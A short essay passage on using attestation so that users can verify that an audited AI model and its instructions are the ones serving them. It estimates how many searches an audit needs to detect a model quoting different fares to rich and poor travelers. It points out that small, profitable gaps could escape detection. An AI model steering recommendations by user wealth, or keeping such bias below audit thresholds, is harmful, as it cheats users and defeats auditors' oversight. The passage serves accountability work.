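Attestation could make such tests more useful. An auditor normally can't be sure that the model they tested is the one users get. If the server's fingerprint also covered the model and its instructions, a user's device could refuse to send requests to any version that hadn't passed an audit. The provider would then make a checkable commitment about how its assistant behaves as well as about what it stores.

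The audit would catch large differences more easily than small ones. If the fares a model recommends varied between searches with a standard deviation of $150, a $200 gap between rich and poor travelers would be distinguishable from chance after about five searches for each group, while a $20 gap would take about 450. A provider earning a 5% commission would make only $1 per booking from that $20 gap, but $100 million over 100 million bookings.
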